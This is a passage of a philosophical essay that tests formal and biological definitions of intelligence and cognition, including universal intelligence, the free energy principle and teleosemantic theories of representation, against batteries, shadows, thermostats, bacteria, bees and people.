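Many people who agree with Levin about cells think his continuum should stop there. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela based their view that all living things are cognitive on autopoiesis, or self-production. A living cell uses food to make its own parts, including the membrane around it, which keeps the chemicals close enough together to go on reacting. If the process stops, the cell falls apart. A thermostat can go unused for ten years and still work, and if its strip breaks, someone has to replace it. A battery's reactions use up its materials and make nothing to replace them.

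Pamela Lyon is a leading researcher in basal cognition, the study of cognition in organisms without brains and of how it evolved. Chis-Ciure and Levin quote her definition of cognition as the ways an organism gets to know its surroundings, values them and deals with them in order to survive, grow and reproduce. The word "organism" excludes thermostats, and the mention of survival also gives a reason to exclude them, since a cold room is bad for the people in it but not for the thermostat. Jaeger and colleagues also appealed to survival to explain why bacteria have goals of their own.

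In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde stated three conditions for being an agent. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. It must be a source of action and not only undergo what happens to it. And it must regulate what it does according to norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. Applied to three cases, the conditions give roughly these answers:

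| Condition | Thermostat | Battery | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks itself off | No, the manufacturer made its case | No, for the same reason | Yes, it builds its own membrane |
| Acts on its surroundings | Yes, in a small way, by switching the heater | Hardly, since it supplies a current but does not control it | Yes, it swims |
| Has its own norms | No, a person sets the dial | No | Yes, it needs food to keep going |

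The gut bacterium *E. coli* is an example of the last column. It swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles to face a new direction and swims again. It tumbles less often when the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, so it gradually moves towards the sugar. The sugar then helps it maintain its membrane and keep swimming and sensing. A thermostat also compares a measurement with a standard, but the warmth it produces doesn't help to keep the thermostat in existence.

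Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde did not restrict agency to living things, and in principle a machine that built and repaired itself could qualify. The protective circuit in a phone battery is an awkward case. It helps to preserve the battery, but it does not make or repair anything, and an engineer chose the voltage at which it cuts off the current.

The scale can start with life even though the boundary of life is blurred, because some things, such as batteries, are clearly not alive. Viruses and mitochondria are borderline cases. A virus contains instructions for making more viruses but needs a cell to carry them out, and the mitochondria in human cells descend from free-living bacteria. Levin uses mitochondria to ask where real preferences are supposed to begin.

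Levin's main objection is that neither a system's material nor its history should matter. He describes evolution as a short-sighted search that makes random changes and keeps what works, and sees no reason why engineers couldn't make minds too. This argument is convincing against the view that only evolved things can have minds. It is less convincing against people who care about self-maintenance, such as Jaeger and colleagues, because they ask what a system does now, not where it came from.

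### The mark of the cognitive

Some philosophers think that even bacteria are too simple to have cognition. In *The Mark of the Cognitive* (2013), Fred Adams and Rebecca Garrison connected cognition with acting for reasons. For example, a person bends down because they believe a flower is a rose and want to smell it. If chemistry can explain every turn a bacterium makes without appeal to beliefs, then on this view its behaviour is well adapted by natural selection but not cognitive.

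Chis-Ciure and Levin discuss a later article, from 2018, in which Adams accused researchers of stretching words like "learning" and "decision" to cover cells and plants. Adams thinks real cognition needs states that represent something, represent it in a particular way, and can be wrong about it. Representing something in a particular way means, for example, that someone can believe a flower is a rose without believing it is their neighbour's prize exhibit, even though it is both. An amoeba following cyclic AMP does not seem to think of the chemical as one thing and not another.

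Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that flatworms have simple versions of all of these. A pattern of voltages in a flatworm's body controls how many heads the worm will grow if someone cuts it. Researchers can change the pattern with a drug. The worm still has one head and looks normal, but when they cut out its middle, that piece grows into a two-headed worm, which produces more two-headed worms when it is cut again. So the pattern stands for a two-headed body that the original worm doesn't have yet and may never have.

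This striking result shows that the worm stores a target that researchers can rewrite. But a thermostat's dial also stores a target that people can change. A dial set to 22 °C in a room at 20 °C represents a temperature that the room does not have and may never reach. On Levin's own axis, a system with only a rewritable target ranks with the thermostat, below anything that learns from rewards. Flatworms do learn, but the voltage pattern doesn't show that they do.

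The philosopher Carrie Figdor has a different objection. She thinks biologists should classify mental abilities partly by their evolutionary history, as they do wings and eyes. On her view, researchers who find something that works like memory in a slime mould can't assume it is the same thing as memory in a mammal. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer that nobody can observe another mind directly, not even another person's, so anyone studying a system can only guess at its goals and see whether the guess leads to better predictions and new discoveries. They also point out that *K* depends on physical costs, which differ between kinds of organisms.

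Levin's replies reflect a worry that definitions discourage experiments. He calls the fear of attributing goals "teleophobia". If everyone had assumed that a gene network was mere machinery, nobody would have tried to train one, and medicine might miss a way of changing how cells respond to a drug without editing genes. Levin thinks that underestimating a system's mind and overestimating it are both harmful, whereas scientists usually consider underestimating it safer.

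He is probably right about the psychology, since people seldom look for what they think is impossible. But researchers can run the same experiments whichever definition they accept. Adams could stimulate the same molecules as Biswas and colleagues, get the same response and call it a change of state, and the drug would help a patient just as much. Calling the network a learner also doesn't commit anyone to calling a battery one. Levin's policy is to try the tools of psychology on everything and keep them where they work, and nobody has yet found a use for them on a battery.

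## Formal definitions broad enough to include simple physical systems

Search efficiency can be calculated only after a researcher has chosen a goal for the system. Some formal definitions seem to avoid this choice because they cover every possible agent, every object that lasts or every use of energy. If one of them gives the battery a positive score, that may be a discovery about batteries, or the formula may give almost anything a positive score.

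### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's informal definition was an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
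- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Rewards are never negative, and the total never exceeds 1.
- *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen universal Turing machine, called the reference machine.
- Σ means adding up the results for every computable environment.

Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no general procedure can find *K*, the length of the shortest program.

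One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head will be right half the time, even if it ignores everything it observes. Suppose the prizes are 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, adding up to 1. The agent can then expect to win 1/2. If the shortest program for the game is 10 bits long, the game has a weight of 1/1,024 and adds about 0.0005 to the agent's score. No other environment can lower the score, because there are no negative rewards.

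Legg and Hutter also describe an environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. If its program were 5 bits long, it would add at least 1/32 to every agent's score. The formula therefore gives a positive score to anything that counts as an agent. Similarly, someone who cannot read can expect to score about 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test with four options per question by ticking the first box every time.

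To score the shadow, we have to decide which of its states count as actions. We could call its action "up" when it lies west of the post and "down" when it lies east. If we look once each morning and once each afternoon, the shadow alternates between up and down. Another of Legg and Hutter's environments gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one, so the shadow would receive every reward. It would do better there than their simplest learner, which records which actions have led to reward after each observation but ignores its own last action. The learner should still have a higher total score, because it can exploit regularities in many other environments.

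In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) changed the formula to allow punishments (negative rewards). Every environment then has a mirror image in which rewards and punishments are swapped. The agent that always guesses one head can expect 1/2 in the coin game and −1/2 in its mirror image. These cancel if the shortest programs for the two games are the same length. They describe a reference machine on which this is always true, because every program begins with one of two keywords, and swapping one for the other turns an environment into its mirror image.

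On such a machine, any agent that ignores rewards scores 0. This includes the battery, the shadow and the thermostat, which senses the temperature but receives no separate signal about how well it is doing. A learner that repeats whatever was rewarded should score above 0. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) also treats 0 as a reasonable score for agents that ignore rewards.

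Both scores for the battery depend on conventions, but the score of zero is better justified. On a four-option test, deducting a third of a mark for each wrong answer lowers the average score for blind guessing from 25 per cent to 0, even though someone who always ticks the first box knows as much as before. Alexander and Hutter also point out that if the reference machine isn't symmetrical, a designer can make every agent's score positive by assigning a very short program to an environment that rewards every agent.

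The thermostat also scores low because the formula includes environments in which switching the heater on cools the room. A thermostat cannot detect when it is in one of these, and it works well only because someone has connected it to a heater. Alexander and Hutter note that a reference machine can treat all actions alike, so that swapping the names of an agent's actions leaves its score unchanged. On such a machine, a thermostat wired backwards, which heats hot rooms and leaves cold ones unheated, would score the same as a normal one.

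### The free energy principle

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle covers anything that stays distinct from its surroundings for a while, and it starts with the boundary between the two. For example, the air around a stone can warm the stone's core only by first warming its surface, so anyone with a full record of the surface temperature learns nothing more about the core by measuring the air. Statisticians call a layer like this a Markov blanket. Friston divides it into sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the surroundings. In a living cell, the sensory states are those of receptors in the membrane, and the active states are those of its pumps.

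A thing that lasts spends most of its time in a limited range of states. A healthy mouse, for example, has a body temperature close to 37 °C. Friston measures how surprising a state is by the negative logarithm of its probability. If the mouse is at its usual temperature 99 per cent of the time, that state has a surprise of 0.01, while a temperature with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of 6.9. To survive, the mouse has to keep its average surprise low. It can't directly calculate the surprise of what it senses, because it would have to consider every possible cause, but it can reduce free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. It does this by improving its estimate of what is causing its sensations, or by acting so that the sensations fit the estimate better.

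A physicist can describe the stone in the same way. In the simplest case, free energy is half the square of the error in an estimate, plus a constant. Suppose the stone's core starts at 10 °C, its surface stays at 20 °C, and the core warms by a tenth of the remaining difference each minute. The core's temperature, minute by minute, is 10, 11, 11.9 and 12.71 °C. A forecaster who first guessed 10 and then corrected a tenth of the remaining error each minute would get the same numbers. So the core behaves as if it were inferring how warm its surroundings are. But the laws of heat already predict these temperatures, and calling them estimates does not improve the prediction.

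In *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, Roman Leventov reads Friston as defining an agent as any collection of variables that interacts with the rest of the universe only through a boundary, and he accepts that this includes "virtually any thing we can think of". Since the interaction runs both ways, the surroundings are an agent too, so if a thermostat models its room, the room also models the thermostat. Leventov even includes successive generations of computer chips.

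Leventov thinks this broad definition leaves people free to study degrees of more specific abilities, such as learning or competence. He measures competence by how well an agent minimises its free energy. By this measure, oddly, the stone is as competent as it can be once its core reaches the temperature of its surface, because the error in our example is then zero. Leventov says that systems in equilibrium with each other do not compute anything from each other's information, so he could add computation as a requirement. But then computation, rather than having a boundary, would separate the interesting agents from the rest.

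This definition includes nearly every object, but it may leave out the shadow, one of the simplest processes. The battery counts as an agent because its case and terminals separate its chemicals from the world. The shadow probably doesn't count because its edge is not a boundary in the required sense, since someone can shine a torch into the middle without first changing the edge.

Jelle Bruineberg and three colleagues criticised the use of these boundaries in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). A Markov blanket began as a tool for working out which variables in a statistical model matter for predicting others. Bruineberg and his colleagues argued that Friston's followers often treat it as a physical boundary that exists whether or not anyone has made a model, and that the mathematics alone does not justify this. For example, if a model of a house includes only heat passing through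 the walls, the walls are a blanket between the rooms and the street. If the model also includes the draught under the front door, the walls are no longer a blanket. A defender can reply that the draught is real and that a better model would include the gap in the blanket. That seems right for houses, but it means that physical facts about heat and air, rather than the mathematics alone, determine where the boundary is.

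The governor on James Watt's steam engines had two metal balls attached to a vertical spindle, which the engine's flywheel turned (*Representation in Dynamical Systems*, 2021). When the wheel sped up, the balls swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve, which slowed the wheel again. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of control without representations, because it has no symbols for the speed and calculates nothing. Yet Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Bruineberg showed in *Predictions in the Eye of the Beholder* (2020) that it can be described in Friston's terms, as a device that predicts and corrects what it senses. As their title suggests, the predictions may be part of the observer's description rather than of the governor.

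*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a reply to Bruineberg and his colleagues, distinguishes being a model from having one. To an outside observer, the governor is a model of the engine, because the height of its balls corresponds to the engine's speed. A brain may have a model, which it can use to imagine things that are not happening. The test is whether supposing that a system has a model leads to new predictions that researchers can check. A person who has smelled roses can imagine the scent before bending down to smell one, and a psychologist can look for effects of that expectation. Nobody has suggested a similar experiment for the stone. The thermostat seems to belong with the governor, because its strip corresponds to the room's temperature.

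Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and three colleagues drew a related distinction in *The Markov Blankets of Life* (2018), using the example of two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam. Small movements of the beam bring the pendulums into step, so each clock's motion comes to carry information about the other's. The researchers called this "mere" active inference because each pendulum responds only to what is happening now. They argued that living things also have models of what would follow from different actions, and can use them to change their relationship with their surroundings. Such models could differ in how far ahead they reach, which fits ordinary gradualism, but a pendulum doesn't look ahead at all.

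### Keeping options open

In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed that intelligent behaviour results from a force that pushes a system towards states with more possible futures. Their formula is

*F* = *T* ∇*S*(*X*, τ).

Here *S* measures the variety of paths the system could take from state *X* over the next period τ. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which *S* rises fastest, and *T* sets the strength of the force.

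A counter on a row of five squares shows how this works. It can move one square left or right at a time but cannot leave the row. The number of different two-move paths depends on where it starts:

| Starting square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible paths | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The force therefore pushes the counter towards the middle, where it has the most options. In one of Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, a particle in a box also moved to the centre. In another, a cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it balanced, because an upright pole can easily go in many directions. Discs in other simulations used a smaller disc as a tool to get an object out of a tube, or worked together to reach something, although nobody had given them these tasks as goals.

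In Edge's *Intelligence As a Property*, Wissner-Gross suggested that walking upright, using tools and cooperating are side effects of a process that tries to maximise future freedom of action. He also argued that intelligence is a process that takes time, so scientists should stop treating it as a fixed property.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in *The New Yorker* in 2013 that ordinary matter does not behave this way. Air molecules do not gather in the middle of a room, and a hanging pole stays down unless something moves it. Entropy does produce some real forces. A stretched rubber band, for example, pulls back largely because its long molecules can coil up in far more ways than they can lie straight. But that force depends on how the molecules can be arranged now. In the simulations, a computer explored where each object could go in the future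 and then pushed it accordingly. Much of the apparent cleverness therefore came from the computer's search.

The proposal therefore doesn't help strong gradualists with the battery. A charged battery can run a bulb, a clock or a radio, but it loses these options as it discharges. Even the thermostat seems to do the reverse of what Wissner-Gross and Freer describe, because it keeps the room within one degree when the temperature could otherwise vary much more. The shadow has no options to keep open, because the sun and the post determine where it falls.

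People often give up options without being any less intelligent for it, as when someone spends all day reading a novel. Keeping options open is often a sensible way to pursue other goals, but the laws of physics don't require anyone to treat it as the only goal.

### Work, energy and information

Defining intelligence as the adaptive control of energy through information usefully separates it from power, since a bomb releases a lot of energy but does not steer it. But the thermostat's score of a thousandth of a unit is an impression, not based on any measurement or formula. The definition also counts only energy that does work relevant to a goal, so someone has to specify the goal.

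Fagan (2025), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, does give a formula:

χ = *W* ÷ *I*.

*W* is the goal-directed work a system does, and *I* is the information it irreversibly processes, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A process is irreversible if it destroys distinctions that nobody can recover from the result, and this has a physical effect, such as releasing heat. To find *W*, Fagan starts with all the changes the system causes in its surroundings, subtracts what would have happened anyway, and keeps only the part that serves a chosen goal.

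Suppose the battery's goal is to light the bulb, and all the heat released inside it counts as irreversible processing. A battery that turns a tenth of its energy into internal heat does nine joules of useful work for every joule it wastes, and one that turns a twentieth into heat does nineteen. At the same temperature, the second battery would count as about twice as intelligent as the first, even if the only difference were its lower internal resistance. If the goal were to save the charge for an emergency, lighting the bulb would do no useful work.

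A thermostat's contact might release a hundredth of a joule of heat as it closes, and a two-kilowatt heater might then run for 20 minutes and supply 2.4 million joules. A person's brain uses about 20 watts, so it uses about 200 joules in the ten seconds it takes to recognise a rose and bend down. The movement does at most a few hundred joules of work. On these figures, the thermostat is roughly a hundred million times more intelligent than the person.

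Fagan could avoid this result by counting the heater as part of the thermostat. However, he suggests drawing a system's boundary as tightly as possible while making the efficiency as high as possible, which seems to leave the heater out. The underlying difference, as Djordjevic notes, is that Fagan's measure counts a system's effects on the world instead of the quality of its internal model. The shadow does no work and processes no information, so its score on Fagan's measure would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

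Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, looks at how much a system raises the chance of outcomes that are unlikely but "valid", meaning that they make sense or are useful in the situation. If such an outcome has probability *P*₀ without the system's influence and *P* with it, the score is

(*P* − *P*₀) ÷ *P*₀.

Suppose a heater switching at random has a 2 per cent chance of keeping the room close to 20 °C all night, and the thermostat always succeeds. The thermostat scores 0.98 ÷ 0.02, or 49, which is within the range of 1 to 99 that Chattopadhyay gives for simple controllers with fixed feedback.

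Passive matter scores 0 "by construction", because it follows the baseline and so *P* equals *P*₀. This contradicts strong gradualism, but only because the definition stipulates the score. The battery also scores 0 if the baseline is an ordinary battery connected to a bulb. If the baseline is the bulb and wire without a battery, the chance that the bulb glows all evening might be one in a million, and the battery would then score 999,999, far more than the thermostat. Someone developing photographs in the same room might count only darkness as a valid outcome, and the battery would then get no credit for lighting the bulb.

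Chattopadhyay accepts that a researcher must choose the baseline, the level of detail and what counts as valid, and calls these choices "the conditions under which the measurement is meaningful". That is a fair description of a measuring tool, but neither this measure nor search efficiency establishes whether the battery has a goal.

The measure also has a problem with high scores, which reflect improbable success at one task more than the breadth that Legg and Hutter wanted to capture. Chattopadhyay estimates that an expert writer scores about 5 × 10¹⁴, because only about ten million of the 5 × 10²¹ possible English sentences are of exemplary quality. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones, scores about 10³¹⁴⁶ for one small reduction in entropy. The demon needs to know a great deal about molecules, but it might be unable to do anything else.

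Chattopadhyay also proves that a system needs an accurate internal simulation to achieve a high score. The proof applies to outcomes inside that simulation, and it assumes that the system cannot make a valid outcome more likely without first identifying it. That assumption may be reasonable for a planner, but it fails for a battery, which makes a bulb more likely to glow without identifying anything.

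In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose two measures, both per joule: how much an agent learns about a chosen feature of its surroundings, and how much control it has over what it senses. They describe the resulting numbers as "benchmark-relative rather than universal".

### Where the goal comes from

Djordjevic acknowledges that physics alone does not determine the goal in his definition, so someone has to supply it. In his example, agents see two independent bits, but only the first bit shows which action will keep an agent going. One agent learns to store that bit, another stores both, and a third stores only the irrelevant one. The first and third use the same amount of energy and store the same amount of information, but the third has learned nothing useful.

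Now suppose that the second bit is the one that matters:

| What the agent stores | Useful bits if the first matters | Useful bits if the second matters |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 0 |
| Both bits | 1 | 1 |
| Second bit | 0 | 1 |

The first and third agents have swapped places, although nothing inside either has changed. A physicist who examined only the agents' memories could not tell which was intelligent by this definition.

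Survival is the most promising basis for deriving a system's goal from physical facts. Djordjevic draws on a 2018 proposal by Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, who counted only the information about its surroundings that a system needs to keep existing. To find out how much it needs, one can imagine scrambling the correlation between the system and its surroundings and ask whether the system would still last as long. A bacterium whose receptors no longer tracked sugar would probably starve sooner. A thermostat whose strip no longer tracked the temperature would let the room freeze, but the thermostat would normally last as long. The battery and the shadow don't need information about their surroundings to keep existing either, so they and the thermostat should all score 0.

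This definition doesn't support strong gradualism, though it fits the view that the scale of intelligence starts with life. It still requires someone to decide that survival is the goal that counts. A firefighter who uses her knowledge of smoke to find a child in a burning house acts intelligently, even if going in shortens her life.

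## Whether recognising a flower is a different kind of process

Even someone with no interest in formulas may feel sure that a battery has no intelligence, because batteries and shadows only undergo physical processes. Recognising a rose is an achievement, and a person can fail at it. A battery going flat is a success only if somebody wants it flat, and a shadow can't succeed or fail at crossing a lawn. On this view, recognising a flower differs from what a battery does in kind, not just in degree.

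The philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that some verbs describe an activity and others describe succeeding at it. A doctor can treat a patient without curing them, and a runner can run without winning. "Look" describes an activity, like "treat" and "run", while "recognise" describes a success, like "cure" and "win". Someone who mistakes a plastic rose for a real one has looked at it but has not recognised it.

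*What do we mean by the word ‘Intelligence’?*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, draws a similar contrast between a ball and a child who chases it. The same forces act on both, but only the child has sensations and emotions. A gradualist about intelligence can accept this contrast because it is about experience. The objection about the rose concerns a person's abilities, so it shouldn't depend on their feelings.

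The objection combines several abilities. The person can identify a flower from different angles, can be wrong about it, and understands something about what a rose is. A system could have one of these without the others, so each needs its own test.

### The same flower from another angle

Suppose a lamp casts a flower's shadow on a screen of 25 squares, and # marks a dark square. If someone turns the flower on its side and raises the lamp, the shadow changes shape and moves down the screen. The picture on the right shows the shadow of a twig.

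```
 upright        on its side       a twig

. # . . .       . . . . .       . # . . .
# # # . .       . . . . .       . # . . .
. # . . .       . # . . .       . # . . .
. # . . .       # # # # .       . # . . .
. . . . .       . # . . .       . . . . .
```

The two pictures of the flower differ in eight squares, but the upright flower and the twig differ in only two. A square-by-square comparison would therefore group the upright flower with the twig, although a person can see that the first two pictures show the same flower.

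A simple rule can also do this by checking for a dark square whose neighbours above, below, left and right are all dark. Both pictures of the flower contain one, and the picture of the twig does not. The whole flower fits on the screen in 24 ways, counting quarter turns, and the rule gives the same answer for all of them, although the shadow is different each time.

A recogniser has to respond to the changes that matter as well as ignore the ones that don't. A kitchen scale shows the same weight whichever way up a rose lies, but it would also show that weight for an equally heavy twig.

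Real flowers are much harder to track than patterns on a screen. *Pointing to a Flower* discusses how a program could follow one flower through a simulation of every molecule in a garden. The program can't rely on a fixed set of molecules, because most of them are replaced, or on a fixed place, because the flower moves. It can't rely on a fixed appearance either, because the flower blooms and wilts, and its neighbours may look just like it.

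The essay suggests drawing an object's boundary so that distant things depend on as little detail about what is inside as possible. The arrangement of a flower's cells stays much the same from day to day. If the boundary stayed behind when the flower moved, the cells outside it would still match the arrangement that had been inside, and a summary of the contents would have to include all that detail. A boundary that moves with the flower avoids this. The idea is untested, but if it is right, people who recognise the same flower on two days are tracking a real feature of its structure.

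The philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan considers this kind of task the central job of cognition. A mind has to keep identifying the same individuals, properties and kinds of thing through different senses and in different conditions, which she thinks is exceedingly difficult.

### Honeybees and pictures of flowers

In 2004 the biologists Shaowu Zhang, Mandyam Srinivasan and two colleagues reported that honeybees can sort pictures of flowers. Their experiment used four sets of pictures, each with one star-shaped flower, one nearly round flower, one plant stem and one landscape. A bee entered a maze through a hole in one picture and then chose among four others. Sugar water lay behind the picture that matched the one at the entrance. The researchers changed the entrance picture every ten minutes and shuffled the choices, so the bees couldn't succeed by returning to the same place.

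After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose the identical picture 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 per cent. They did just as well with two sets of pictures they had never seen, scoring 62 and 61 per cent.

In a harder test, none of the choices was identical to the picture at the entrance. A bee that had flown through one star-shaped flower had to choose a different star-shaped flower, which might be another colour. The bees preferred the right type in every case, even when all four choices were new to them. Two bees scored between 57 and 85 per cent in these tests. The bees could also match colour pictures with their grey versions.

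When all the pictures were identical, the bees chose at random, so they weren't finding the sugar by smell. In a separate experiment, bees learned to tell apart two pictures of the same type, scoring between 63 and 78 per cent where guessing would give 50. So the bees had grouped flowers together even though they could tell them apart. One weakness is that the bees still got sugar for correct choices during the tests, though each test allowed only about two visits per bee.

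The researchers thought a bee might only be comparing how strongly two pictures excite several sets of nerve cells, each sensitive to a different feature, and they did not conclude that bees have a concept of a flower. Benard, Stach and Giurfa (2006) reviewed such studies and thought it fair to say that honeybees categorise what they see, although most of the experiments still needed better controls.

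The features the bees use aren't obvious. *Getting to the start line* notes that the flowers bees visit, such as lilacs, thistles and tomato flowers, share no single set of features. According to *Morphological Complexity as a Floral Signal*, researchers once debated whether insects store something like a snapshot of a flower or pick out features such as the length of its edges. Many now think insects pick out features and combine them in an ordered arrangement.

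The mechanism may be fairly simple. *Insect Bio-inspired Neural Network Provides New Evidence on How Simple Feature Detectors* describes two small model circuits, based on recordings from bees' nerve cells, which the researchers did not adjust for any particular visual task. The results suggest that simple detectors can be enough for a bee to generalise from one pattern to another. Bees can also make a difficult task easier. They had seemed to learn the concepts "above" and "below" in other experiments, but Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018), in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, found that they flew a fixed route past the shapes and inspected them one at a time. This meant they only had to tell one shape from another.

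These findings make bees seem less like people, but they don't make bees seem like shadows. A simple rule can still group the right pictures together, as the rule for the 25 squares does.

### Being wrong about a flower

A good plastic rose can fool a person standing two metres away. It also casts the same shadow as a real rose, but nobody would say the shadow had made a mistake. Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, points out that there are two ways of not being a true representation. A theory of the mind has to explain the difference between the person's belief, which is false, and the shadow, which doesn't represent anything.

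Resemblance does not explain representation, because it runs in both directions. A rose and its shadow resemble each other equally. Representation usually runs in only one direction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes, so the word "rose" can stand for roses without roses standing for the word.

Another simple theory is that a brain state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that this theory makes mistakes impossible. For example, a plastic rose sometimes causes the same brain state as a real one. On this theory, that state must mean "a rose or a plastic rose", so a person who seems to mistake the plastic rose for a real one is actually right. Loose definitions of representation also count too many things as representations. Tonneau's *Review of Ramsey*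 mentions definitions under which a climber's blood represents altitude and rocks know how to roll down a hill.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske started with natural signs. In his sense, a compass needle indicates north only if, in the circumstances, it wouldn't point that way unless north were in that direction. If a nearby magnet pulls the needle round, it no longer indicates north, so indication can never be wrong. *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of lecture notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains that Dretske found this basic kind of "aboutness" even in compasses and thermostats. Batteries and shadows seem to have it too, because a battery's voltage shows roughly how much charge is left and a shadow shows where the sun is.

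To explain how a representation can be wrong, Dretske proposed that a state represents something if its function is to indicate that thing, since a state can fail to perform its function. Feser (2010) describes Dretske's example of a faulty doorbell that rings by itself. People still take the sound to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate this. People give the bell this function, so Dretske looked instead for functions that come from biological needs.

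Dretske considered sea bacteria that live without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down to mud with little oxygen. A person with a bar magnet can lead the bacteria upwards to their deaths. Dretske saw that whether this is a natural mistake depends on the magnets' function. They are wrong if their function is to indicate the way to the mud, but still right if it is only to indicate the direction of the nearest magnetic field.

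Dretske therefore suggested in 1986 that a creature can represent something definite only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. A person can learn to recognise roses by their scent, leaves or thorns, and could always learn another way. No fixed list of signals would cover all of these, so he thought the person's state must represent the rose itself. Dretske later dropped this as a general requirement. It seemed to exclude anything that creatures perceive without learning to, and philosophers disagree about whether it solved the problem. In *Indication and adaptation* (1992), Godfrey-Smith argued that Dretske's combination of indication and function fails, but that its failure points towards a better theory.

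Millikan relies more on how an organism uses a signal. In her theory, something produces a representation, something else responds to it, and evolution or learning has fitted the two together. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors survive when danger was nearby, so the splash means danger. If there is no danger, the splash is false and the other beavers waste energy diving.

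Honeybees also fit her theory. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance, and the length and direction of its run show other bees how far and in which direction to fly. If someone has since removed the food, the dance is false. The bacteria's magnets can be wrong too, because reaching the mud helped earlier bacteria survive, and following a magnetic field helped only when it led them there.

Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or some red flowers. The mutation spreads only because this happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state they are in when they see red seems to represent the absence of predators, but Pietroski thinks it obviously represents red. It may be possible to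 say that a creature is wrong without being able to say exactly what it is wrong about.

The flowers of some orchids look and smell so much like female bees that males mistake them for mates and try to mate with them. In *Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid*, researchers trained honeybees to distinguish the markings on such flowers. The bees were right more than 70 per cent of the time when the flowers came from different plants, but did no better than chance with flowers from the same plant. A deceived male that learned to avoid one flower's markings might therefore avoid the whole plant, correcting its mistake.

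### A thermostat beside a lamp

Suppose a lamp next to the thermostat keeps the strip at 21 °C while the room is at 17 °C. The heater stays off, although nothing has broken. The strip's reading is correct if its function is to register its own temperature, but four degrees too high if its function is to register the room's. Dretske's problem with the bacteria has the same form.

Millikan's theory favours the second answer. The strip produces a signal that the heater responds to, and the heater can keep people comfortable only if that signal matches the state of the room. The thermostat has this function because people designed it, but Millikan allows things to derive functions from whatever produces them. Her theory therefore seems to count a mismatch as an error, even though the standard comes from people.

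By Dretske's 1986 standard, the thermostat has not clearly made a mistake, because it has only one way of detecting a cold room and can't learn another. But suppose an engineer adds a sensor by the sofa and a button for people to press when they feel cold, and the device gradually learns to ignore the strip whenever the lamp is on. We would have a better reason to say that it represents the room's temperature and that the lamp used to make it misrepresent that temperature. A device could learn one new way of detecting a cold room or twenty, so this improvement comes in degrees.

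The battery and the shadow are different from the thermostat, since neither has a signal that something else uses as a guide.

### Understanding what a rose is

Even a system that recognises flowers and makes mistakes may not understand anything. Ryle noticed that people don't call a clock intelligent for keeping good time, or a circus seal for performing its tricks perfectly. They give the credit to the clockmaker and the trainer. For Ryle, an intelligent agent must apply a standard and correct its own performance, not just meet the standard.

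Ryle contrasted habit with skill. In a habit, each performance is a copy of the one before, whereas someone exercising a skill learns from each performance. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests each foothold and is ready for a slip. Similarly, someone who has been fooled by a plastic rose may touch the petals next time. The thermostat responds the same way every winter. The seal is a harder case, because Ryle was talking about a drilled routine, and the same animal may show plenty of skill when it hunts fish.

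Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, uses the example of a piece of iron. It rusts in damp air and not in dry air, so it reliably sorts its surroundings into two kinds. It does so whether the damp comes from rain, fog or a leaking pipe. But Brandom says the iron has no concept of damp, and he says the same about a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red.

Brandom argues that having a concept means knowing what follows from applying it, what applying it rules out and what would be a reason to apply it. Someone who has the concept of a rose knows that a rose is a flower, that it isn't a tulip and that it will wilt. If they learn that a rose is plastic, they stop expecting it to wilt. The iron rusts when it is damp but draws no conclusions from being damp.

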